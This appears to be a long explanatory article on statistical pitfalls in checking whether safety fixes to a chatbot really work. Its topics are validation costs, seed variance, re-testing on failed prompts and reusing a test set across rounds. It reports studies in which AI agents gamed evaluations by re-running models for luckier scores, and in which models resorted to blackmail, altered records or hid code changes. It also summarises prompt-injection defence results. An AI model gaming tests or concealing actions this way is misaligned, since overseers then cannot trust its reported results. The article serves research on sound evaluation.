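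This method requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Each random division of the data into 10 folds requires 10 fits that leave out one fold and 45 that leave out two, so 200 divisions require 11,000 fits. For a small logistic regression, this takes about ten seconds on a personal computer. If each safety training run takes a day, 11,000 runs one after another would take about 30 years. A developer with enough hardware could do many runs at once but would still have to pay for all of them. A new test of a few hundred prompts costs far less than even one training run.

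### Validating the whole process

In medical statistics, where a study may have only a few hundred patients, some statisticians consider any held-out set a waste. They would fit the model to every patient and use the bootstrap to check the process that produced it. The bootstrap simulates new data sets by drawing items from the existing one at random, with replacement. Each new set is the same size as the original, but some items are repeated and about 37% of the originals are missing. The analyst repeats the entire modelling process on each new set, including the choice of variables and settings, and tests the resulting model on the items left out.

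This makes sound use of the data and avoids the common mistake of validating only the final fitting step and ignoring the choices that came before it. But it measures how well the whole process performs. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023), written for biomedical researchers, states that its interval is for the average performance of models trained this way, not for the one fitted model. The paper's method also reduces the computing required. Instead of repeating several hundred train-test splits within every bootstrap sample, it uses a statistical model to separate the variation between data sets from the variation between splits.

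*Cross-validation* shows that, under ordinary least squares, two common bootstrap estimates of error are, like a held-out score, independent of how well the particular refitted model performs, given the features. This hardly matters for a doctor using a regression with ten predictors fitted to a thousand patients. Such models are stable, so any two would perform almost equally well, and the case for the bootstrap is strong.

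This is also difficult for a chatbot developer because the whole process has to be repeated for every bootstrap sample. A computer can redo a choice of variables 300 times, but if a team reads the failures, argues about which ones matter and writes new training examples, a team that hadn't seen the earlier results would have to do all of that again for each sample.

### If the new version is probably no worse

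Engineers who assess safety software for nuclear plants face a similar problem when an operator replaces a system that has a long record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine what an assessor can conclude about the new system from that record, given a stated confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

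Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor writes down a prior, a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with test results. Few people can defend a complete distribution, so in the conservative version the assessor states only a few beliefs they can justify. The assessor then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a more recent explanation of the method.

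Write $r_A$ for the true failure rate of the old version and $r_B$ for that of the new one. The assessor states two beliefs:

$$\Pr(r_A \le p_A) = 1 - \alpha_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(r_B \le r_A) = c$$

So $\alpha_A$ is the remaining doubt about the old version, and $c$ is the confidence that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs are true together with probability at least $c - \alpha_A$, and in that case the new failure rate is at most $p_A$. In all other cases the assessor has said nothing about it, so the worst possibility is a system that always fails. Therefore, as long as $c$ is larger than $\alpha_A$,

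$$\mathbb{E}[r_B] \le 1 - (c - \alpha_A)(1 - p_A)$$

The chatbot failed 12 times in 400. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that the tested model's rate is 5.2% or less is now at least 97.5%, so $p_A = 0.052$ and $\alpha_A = 0.025$. If the developer is 90% confident that the changed model is no worse, its expected failure rate is at most $1 - 0.875 \times 0.948 \approx 17\%$.

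This is more than three times the upper end of the old interval. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 10% doubt, because the developer hasn't ruled out that a worse model would be catastrophically worse. If the developer could show separately that the new rate can't exceed 10%, the same calculation would give 5.8%.

A few new prompts do much of this work. Littlewood and colleagues extend the bound to cases where the new system passes some tests without failing, and for the chatbot their formula gives these limits on the expected failure rate:

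| Confidence that the new model is no worse | No new prompts | 10 new prompts, no failures | 50 new prompts, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 17.1% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

Passing ten prompts is enough to make it very unlikely that the new model is catastrophically bad. But no number of passes brings the limit below 5.2%, because a model that is no worse than the old one may still be exactly as bad. The formula also applies only if the new model passes every prompt. Littlewood and colleagues were considering systems that fail perhaps once in a thousand demands or less often. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 3% passes 50 prompts in a row only 22% of the time.

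They also warn against using the distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut is too optimistic once test results come in, although it looks cautious. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst case for the new system is an expected rate of 2.6 in 100,000, while the shortcut gives 0.9 in 100,000. The shortcut leaves out the possibility that the new system is better than the old one only where the old one was bad, and only by enough to pass the tests.

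The answer then depends on how $c$ is chosen. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case of an assessor putting a number on it. They suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, arguing that programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. In the table, that value makes the old evidence nearly worthless until some new prompts have been run.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, propose basing the number on how often fixes to similar systems have reduced reliability. They consider it too harsh to reject old evidence unless the system and its conditions of use are identical, as the industrial standard IEC 61508 does. But in one of their examples, with a failure-rate target of 1 in 100 million, evidence from the old version helps most at about 460 million failure-free runs. Beyond that, each further success by the old version reduces confidence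 in the new one, because a nearly perfect record is hard to match and the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude a new version that is much worse.

### How much fine-tuned language models vary

All these arguments would be easier to make if models from slightly different training runs behaved almost identically. Recent measurements are mixed on whether they do, and most come from small models.

The most encouraging result is that retrained models can fail on largely the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with a billion parameters each and tested them on more than 3,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Two models that started from the same pretrained model and saw the same safety data in a different order had almost the same weak spots, with a correlation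 of 0.984 between their prompt-by-prompt rates of non-refusal. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining run also differed, even with the same pretraining data. A developer who repeats only the safety training can therefore expect the new model to have most of the old weaknesses.

The order of the safety data mattered more for a model's overall failure rate, where it accounted for 19% of the variance between the 150 models (uncertainty range 11% to 37%). The rest came from the choice of pretraining data and from the pretraining run. These shares don't show how many percentage points separate two models, which the developer needs to know to correct an interval.

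Two other studies do report differences in percentage points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data. They trained each model five times per data set, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the resulting models complied with between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model and two seeds. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by up to 2.3 points, and the rate of needless refusals by up to 8 points.

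These are the largest differences found, so typical ones are smaller. Suppose retrained versions of the chatbot typically differed by about 1.2 points, half of the 2.3-point gap in unsafe answers. Their failure rates would then have a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the old test score gave no information specific to the new model, the nominal 95% interval from that test would contain the new model's rate only about two thirds of the time. This is a rough guess, since the spread probably depends on the model's size and how often it fails.

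Some of the measured variation does not come from training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts on unchanged models with sampling randomness turned off, and between 5% and 12% of the prompts still switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The causes were small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and inconsistent grading. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of one model gave noticeably different scores at ordinary settings. A developer who compares two seeds using one test run for each will overestimate how much the models differ.

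Checkpoints from the same training run also vary, and not always in the same direction. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, compliance with unsafe requests rose or stayed level as fine-tuning continued. In *Safety for Whom?*, results went up and down from one pass through the data to the next. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), one automatic grader scored a one-billion-parameter model's answers as less harmful after the fifth pass than after the first, while another grader scored the model as complying with more of the unsafe requests. A later checkpoint can therefore be worse on one measure even if it is no worse on another.

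The stability argument requires a developer to know, to a precision of about one in a million, how much a single training prompt can change the model's behaviour on other prompts. Nested cross-validation and the bootstrap require less knowledge, but they need hundreds or thousands of complete training runs. Conservative Bayesian inference is the only one of these methods that a developer could apply now, and it needs a defensible value for $c$.

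The developer could estimate that value from its own record of how often earlier fixes made the model worse. But building the record takes fresh prompts for each version, and small tests measure the change imprecisely. With 400 new prompts for each version and failure rates around 3%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If a fix raised the failure rate from 3% to 4%, the developer would usually miss the increase and record the model as no worse.

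## What changes when the model is fine-tuned on the test items it failed?

You learn much less about the released model than it seems when you run the fixed chatbot on the old 400 prompts again. This is the obvious way to check a fix and takes almost no effort, and the chatbot will probably pass nearly all of the prompts.

The refitting results in *Cross-validation* don't cover this kind of change, because the developer trains a finished chatbot further on a narrow set of data chosen from its failures. Nothing in that procedure preserves the chatbot's behaviour on other prompts unless the developer also mixes in ordinary training data.

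The old interval, 1.7% to 5.2%, still describes the tested chatbot, but the fixed one could be better or worse.

### Re-running the old prompts

Suppose the fixed chatbot passes all 400 prompts. If the prompts were fresh, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.75%, because a model with that rate has only a 5% chance of passing all 400. That bound is invalid here because the prompts aren't fresh. The developer trained the chatbot on 12 of them. The old chatbot passed the other 388, so they can reveal new failures but not old ones that survived the fix.

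Let $g$ be the share of the old chatbot's failures that the fix removes on fresh prompts. Let $r$ be the rate of new failures, meaning the share of all prompts that the old chatbot handled properly and the new one doesn't. Then

$$\text{new rate} = \text{old rate} \times (1 - g) + r$$

The re-run measures only $r$. If the fix removes half of the old failures and adds new ones at a rate of $r$ = 0.5%, the true rate is 3% × 0.5 + 0.5% = 2.0%, but the re-run shows about 0.5%, or two failures. The table gives other combinations, assuming an old rate of 3% and that training fixes all 12 prompts.

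| Old failures removed on fresh prompts ($g$) | New failures ($r$) | True failure rate | Expected rate on the old 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

A chatbot that has only memorised 12 replies gets a perfect score. Another, whose overall error rate has risen to 3.5%, still appears to have improved from 3% to 2%.

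The 388 prompts still have some value if the developer kept them out of the fix, because they are then a random sample of the prompts that the old chatbot handled properly. If the fixed chatbot fails on none of them, $r$ is below about 0.9%, with 97.5% confidence. But they give no information about $g$, so a cautious developer has to assume that the fix removed nothing. Adding the old upper limit of 5.2% gives a new upper limit of about 6.1%, with 95% confidence. Without fresh prompts, even a perfect re-run therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than the developer could make before the fix.

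### Failures that disappear without a fix

The chatbot might have passed the 12 prompts the second time even without training. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so they can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time.

In the extreme case, the chatbot has an independent 3% chance of failing each prompt on every run. If it is run again unchanged on its 12 failures, it fails an average of 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 of them and has a 69% chance of passing all 12. This is regression to the mean, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. A developer who re-runs only those 12 prompts will therefore probably see no failures. A re-run of all 400 would still show about 12, because the chatbot also fails about 11.6 of the 388 prompts it passed before.

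Chance also distorts the terms of the formula. In this extreme case, comparing two runs of an unchanged chatbot gives $g$ = 97% and $r$ = 2.9%. The total is still 3%, but $g$ no longer measures the effect of the fix. If instead the same 12 prompts fail every time, any improvement on them comes from the training. Real models are probably somewhere in between. If 6% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, the unchanged chatbot will fail about 6 of the 12 again.

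*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Zhang and Long reanalysed a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of task-specific instructions. They used some of the runs to pick out the combinations of agent and task where skills seemed to do harm. In those runs, skills lowered the average score for the selected combinations by 55.6 percentage points. In held-out runs, the loss for combinations chosen this way averaged only 6.9 points.

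How much chance matters depends on the model and the task. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that testing each prompt only once or a few times underestimates the risk of failure in use. But *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeated runs of agents that call software tools added almost no information once sampling randomness was turned off. To account for chance, the developer can rerun the old chatbot alongside the new one, with the same prompts and settings, and count only the difference between their results as the effect of the fix.

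Selecting failures more strictly also helps. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only tasks that an agent had failed three times in a row. A prompt that fails at random 3% of the time has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of failing three times in a row, while one that fails half the time has a 1 in 8 chance.

Some AI systems have already tried to exploit this kind of luck. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce misbehaviour in other models. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions. In 26 of those 39, the agent had run the same model again to try for a better score.

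### Old failures as a test for a new model

A test made up of one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage against every other model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the model scores zero on such a test by construction, so its absolute score doesn't measure its ability. A second chatbot with the same 3% failure rate but unrelated weak spots would fail only about 0.36 of the 12 prompts on average, and would look nearly perfect.

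*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 language models. An algorithm reduced four sets of questions to those that were hard for a chosen model. Scores generally fell for all the models, but much further for those built on the same pretrained model as the chosen one. The ranking of the models also depended on which model was used for filtering.

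Such a test therefore gives a successor a bigger advantage the less closely it is related to the tested model. Chang and colleagues found that models sharing a pretrained model have nearly the same weak spots, so a lightly retrained chatbot would still fail most of the 12 prompts if the developer hadn't trained on them. A chatbot from a new pretraining run would pass more of them even if it were no safer.

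Failed items are also more likely to be faulty. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, the filtered sets contained a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. In the chatbot test, if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, about 4 of the 12 failures would be grading errors. The developer would then train the chatbot to change about four acceptable replies.

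### Training on 12,000 failures

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, ran much the same experiment on a larger scale with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They generated pairs of yes/no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard or below it, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. They then trained the model on 12,000 pairs it had failed, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve its other abilities.

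They then tested it on 1,500 other failed pairs, with different images, and on 747 pairs sampled whether or not the model had failed them. One of the two researchers labelled the 747 pairs without seeing any model's answers.

| Test | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Other failed pairs | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Unselected pairs, all types | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Unselected pairs, spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
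| Unselected pairs, negation | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Unselected pairs, negation about absent objects | 88.0% | 65.9% |
| Matching captions to one of two images | 74.3% | 49.6% |

The untrained model passed 10% of the questions it had failed in the original search because the test used slightly different instructions. When Qi and Wang also rephrased the questions, it passed 25%. Without retesting the untrained model, they would have credited the training with those passes too.

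On the unselected pairs, training fixed 73.8% of the old errors and made 4.9% of the previously correct answers wrong. The old error rate was 12.6%, so the new rate should be 12.6% × 0.262 + 87.4% × 0.049 = 7.6%, which matches the measured accuracy of 92.4%.

This fix was worthwhile because the model had failed often. With the same two percentages, the chatbot's failure rate would rise from 3% to 3% × 0.262 + 97% × 0.049 = 5.5%. Safety training won't produce exactly these percentages, but the chatbot gives 32 good replies for every bad one, so breaking even a small share of the good ones can outweigh the repairs. A fix that removes 73.8% of the chatbot's failures lowers its failure rate only if it breaks fewer than 2.3% of the good replies.

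The negation results show how a test of old failures misses such losses. The trained model got 88.9% of the other failed negation pairs right, but its accuracy on unselected negation pairs fell by nine points. All the losses were on questions about absent objects, such as whether there is "no toaster" in a picture without one. These questions made up only 6% of the negations in training but half of those in the unselected test.

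Some of the apparent repair also came from patterns in the wording. A simple classifier given the questions without the images got 93.7% of the failed negation pairs right, but only 50% of the unselected ones. The failed pairs evidently shared verbal clues that a model could learn instead of using the images.

Qi and Wang also trained a model on 12,000 pairs drawn at random, regardless of failure. It scored clearly worse than the model trained on failures on the other failed pairs, at 73.4%, but almost the same on the unselected pairs, at 92.0%. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that choosing failures mainly raised the score on failures, and that a random sample, which is what refitting adds, was about as good for overall accuracy.

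Wrong labels were a bigger problem. In an audit of 100 failed pairs, 37 were labelled with a wrong answer. Qi and Wang therefore had three other AI models check the pairs before training. When they skipped this check, accuracy on unselected pairs fell to 80.8%, lower than before fine-tuning. None of the standard benchmarks they used during development revealed the problem.

Even the unselected pairs came from the same question generator as the training data. On an independent set of photos that show one object under another, the untrained model answered both yes/no questions correctly for 84.5% of the photos, and the trained model for 26.4%. The trained model could still pick the right caption for these photos, so it could still see the difference but had learned to answer these yes/no questions badly.

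### Fixes that stop at the test

Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections, each paired with a safe response. The company then tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the older Gemini 2.0. Those attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

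Attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded far more often. In an email scenario, the strongest of three automated methods succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 and 99.8% against Gemini 2.0. In a calendar scenario, which used a tool absent from the training data, it succeeded 94.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it would have overestimated the model's robustness without these new attacks.

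The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from its predecessor in many other ways. The strongest attack a search can find is also a worst case, not a random sample. Weaker methods did become much less effective, and the success rate of one fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. But testing only the old attacks would have shown a drop of 74 points, while the success rate of the strongest fresh attack in the calendar scenario fell by about 5 points.

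Anthropic had a similar experience with a test of whether its Claude models would resort to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional workplace scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

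However, training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

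A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog looked for other problems in new simulated workplaces. Despite the progress on the original blackmail test, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

Agents can also learn from failures without any change to the underlying model. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems in which an agent updates its notes, its written skills or the software around it after failing a task. They used ten language models in four environments, including online shopping and household tasks. The agents later solved some of the tasks they had failed, but they seldom improved for long on unseen tasks, and some got worse.

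Wrong lessons were only part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in five configurations, using only lessons they had verified as correct. The agents then solved more of the tasks they had previously failed, but in four of the five configurations they did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on new tasks.

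### Fixes that carried over

Kutasov and colleagues also found a fix that worked beyond the test. They trained Claude on conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, whereas in the test scenarios the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice data matched the best earlier result, which had taken 85 million, and the model also did better on the broader assessment. The success depended heavily on the quality of the replies. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the principles Anthropic has written for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

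The widest range of successful fixes comes from Chen and colleagues. Their AI agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark items for training. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents reused the same benchmarks over many rounds, but the unseen one was not used to choose these top-scoring methods.

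In these successful cases, the developers used the failed test items to identify a general weakness, then trained on different material. The chatbot's developer could do the same with the 12 failures, though nobody has yet shown that this works reliably for failure rates as low as 3%.

Even a few failures can be enough to improve an agent's performance on other tasks. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes an AI model trained to edit the software that surrounds an agent. On each of three benchmarks, the model examined 10 of the agent's failures and made one edit. The agent's success rate on the other 1,270 tasks rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points. When two frontier models made edits based on the same failures, the agent did slightly worse on average. Telling good edits from bad ones required testing the agent on tasks outside the 10 failures.

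### Damage elsewhere

A fix can also harm abilities unrelated to the failures. Qi and Wang's model lost a third of its accuracy in matching captions to one of two images, a task absent from its training data. The failed pairs probably didn't cause this loss, because accuracy fell about as far, to 48.4%, when Qi and Wang trained the model on the ordinary instruction data alone. Adding examples with several images to the training data recovered about half of the loss on average, but the results varied widely between training runs.

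Fine-tuning can do similar harm in programming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven coding models with their fine-tuned versions on 7,539 examples from three benchmarks. The success rate fell from 52.4% to 43.1%, although at least two of the models had gained more than 13% on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software repairs. Nearly half of the new failures were answers that the test software couldn't read or run because of their format, and the rest were real mistakes.

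Such damage is not inevitable. *ProbeLLM* (2026) trained two models on errors that an automated search had found. Their results on error-prone questions improved, and their general performance remained stable. The gains faded beyond 150 to 200 training examples.

Training on bad examples can have surprising side effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

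A developer who fixes safety failures trains on good replies, so this effect is unlikely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the misbehaviour largely disappears when the same code appears in training as material for a security course. But Fraser and colleagues found that some models complied with unsafe requests more often after training on harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the effect of bad examples is robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but that researchers still disagree about why it is so broad. A developer therefore can't predict $r$ by reading the training data, and has to measure it.

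Fixes for safety failures can also make a model refuse too much. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful answers. On some of the models, they tried four techniques that suppress such answers by altering the model's internal activity while it runs. They then tested harmful variants of each prompt and harmless prompts that shared its structure or key words. Some techniques that blocked most harmful variants also made the models refuse many harmless prompts, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

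These techniques don't retrain the model, so fine-tuning may have different effects. Either way, the chatbot's developer could not detect over-refusal with the existing prompts, because all 2,000 ask for dangerous help. A chatbot that refused every request would pass the old 400 prompts and any number of new ones from the same source.

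## What happens when the same test is used through several rounds of fixing?

If a fixed model fails a test, the developer will usually fix it again and run another test. Each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck, even if the developer collects fresh prompts every time.

### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose the developer wants evidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below 5% before releasing it, and sets a pass mark that a model with a rate of exactly 5% would meet 5% of the time. The chatbot's rate is exactly 5%. After each failed test, the developer makes another fix and tests again with new prompts, but none of the fixes changes the rate. The chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%, in five rounds and 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%, in ten.

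With 400 prompts, this standard's 5% risk limit allows at most 12 failures. A chatbot with a 5% failure rate then has a 3.6% chance of passing a single test and a 30% chance of passing at least one of ten. At a 6% failure rate, those chances are 0.4% and 4%, so repeated attempts mainly help models close to the limit.

An outsider who sees only the last test can't tell this has happened, because the result looks the same as a pass on the first attempt. A stricter pass mark in each round solves the problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) splits the total allowance for errors across the candidate versions. This is valid if the developer freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it.

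### How a test influences a model that never trains on it

New prompts take time and money to collect, so developers are tempted to keep using the ones they have. Adaptive reuse means testing a model repeatedly on the same test set while using earlier results to guide changes to the model.

Suppose the developer makes ten changes to the chatbot without training on the 400 test prompts. Each change removes a random twelfth of the existing failures and creates an equal number of new ones, so the true failure rate stays at 3%. The developer re-runs the 400 prompts after each change and keeps the change only if the number of failures falls. After ten rounds, the count drops from 12 to about 8 on average, an apparent improvement from 3% to 2%. This happens because the developer keeps only changes that happen to do well on these particular prompts, and each round starts from the last version kept.

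Mistakes of this kind are common when the versions are close in quality. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives an example in which the true average of some measurements is zero. One model always predicts zero, and another predicts the average of its training data. The first is always better, but the second gets a better test score if the test average is on the same side of zero as the training average and at least half as far from zero. With an 80/20 split, this happens 42% of the time, however large the data set. Lei proposes reporting a set of models that contains the best one with a stated probability, instead of a single winner.

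A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that the held-out data confirmed, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, even though that set had 10,000 items and the analyst had used it only to check attributes one at a time.

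### Two algorithms that limit the damage

Dwork and colleagues propose placing an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. Their reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, answers questions about averages, such as a model's failure rate:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
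3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few involve overfitting.

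This guarantee requires far more data than most safety testers have. For ten questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 100 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, including a threshold of four percentage points, and still prevented overfitting. But that threshold is too coarse for the chatbot, because if it fails on none of its training prompts and 3% of the held-out ones, the algorithm will usually report a failure rate of 0%.

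Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for machine learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit models for scoring on hidden data. The algorithm keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step $\eta$, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. With scores expressed as error rates, $n$ test items and $R_t$ for the score on display after $t$ submissions, the guarantee is

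$$\Pr\left(\left|\text{lowest true error so far} - R_t\right| > \varepsilon + \eta\right) \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

The first term in the exponent reflects the usual benefit of more test items. The second is the penalty for reusing the test. It stays small because the error rate can fall by a full step only about $1/\eta$ times, so a participant sees few changes and can learn little about the hidden data from them.

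Blum and Hardt tested the algorithm with an attack in which a participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden yes/no labels, 1,000 random submissions can raise the reported accuracy to about 61% when full scores are shown, although the true accuracy is 50%. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias under a similar attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

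The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is also too weak to be useful for the chatbot. With 400 prompts and ten submissions, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the lowest true failure rate is within about 40 percentage points of the published one.

### Pass-or-fail answers as a tree

A developer can get stronger guarantees by accepting even less feedback. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) consider a medical device maker that keeps updating its software and learns only whether each update passes. Several of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration.

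The maker's first update can't depend on the test data. The second can depend on the data only through whether the first was approved, so there are two possible second updates. There are four possible third updates, and so on. Over $T$ rounds, the possibilities form a tree with $2^T - 1$ tests, or 1,023 for ten rounds. The maker follows only one path, but every possible update is fixed before anyone looks at the data, so an ordinary test of each is valid. If the error allowances of all the tests in the tree add up to 5%, the chance of approving any unacceptable update is at most 5%.

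Dividing the allowance equally gives each of the 1,023 tests 0.005%, and few real improvements could pass such a strict test. Feng and colleagues therefore move most of an update's allowance to later tests when the update passes. This is safe because a correct approval doesn't use up any of the permitted errors.

For example, with three rounds and a total allowance of 10%, each of the seven tests starts with 1.43%. If 80% of a test's allowance passes to the next test after an approval, the second test gets 1.43% + 0.8 × 1.43% = 2.57%. A second approval raises the third test's allowance to 3.49%.

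Two refinements use the similarity between successive updates. One adjusts for the correlation between the updates tested since the last approval. In the other, the developer describes in advance how it would update the model if it saw no test results, and the test has more statistical power for updates that stay close to that plan.

In a first simulation, a developer deliberately tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases over 50 rounds. The original model was already the best possible, so approving any update was a mistake. When each update was tested at the 10% level without correction, at least one worse model was approved 75% of the time. The corrected methods all kept this risk to about 10%.

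A second simulation measured how many good updates passed the test. The developer kept refitting a model as new data arrived and could test it up to 15 times on the same 800 cases. The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
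| Recycling, adjusted for correlation between updates | 5 |
| Recycling, with an update plan stated in advance | 5.5 |

The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care data, but the differences were smaller.

The tree is much smaller if the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier round must have ended in a fail, so each round has only one possible history, and ten rounds need only ten tests. If the 5% is divided equally among those tests, the chatbot's pass mark falls from 12 failures to 9, and the same 400 prompts can be used in all ten rounds.

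This works only if the developer never learns which prompts failed, but a team fixing safety failures usually wants that information. There are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible lists of 12 failed prompts out of 400. Splitting the allowance across a tree with that many branches leaves practically none for any single test.

### The same idea for AI agents

AI agents now run such loops themselves, proposing changes to a system and keeping those that score well. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the tree method to these loops in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* They tell the agent only which change, if any, they have accepted, and they give more of the error allowance to early rounds and to histories with few acceptances.

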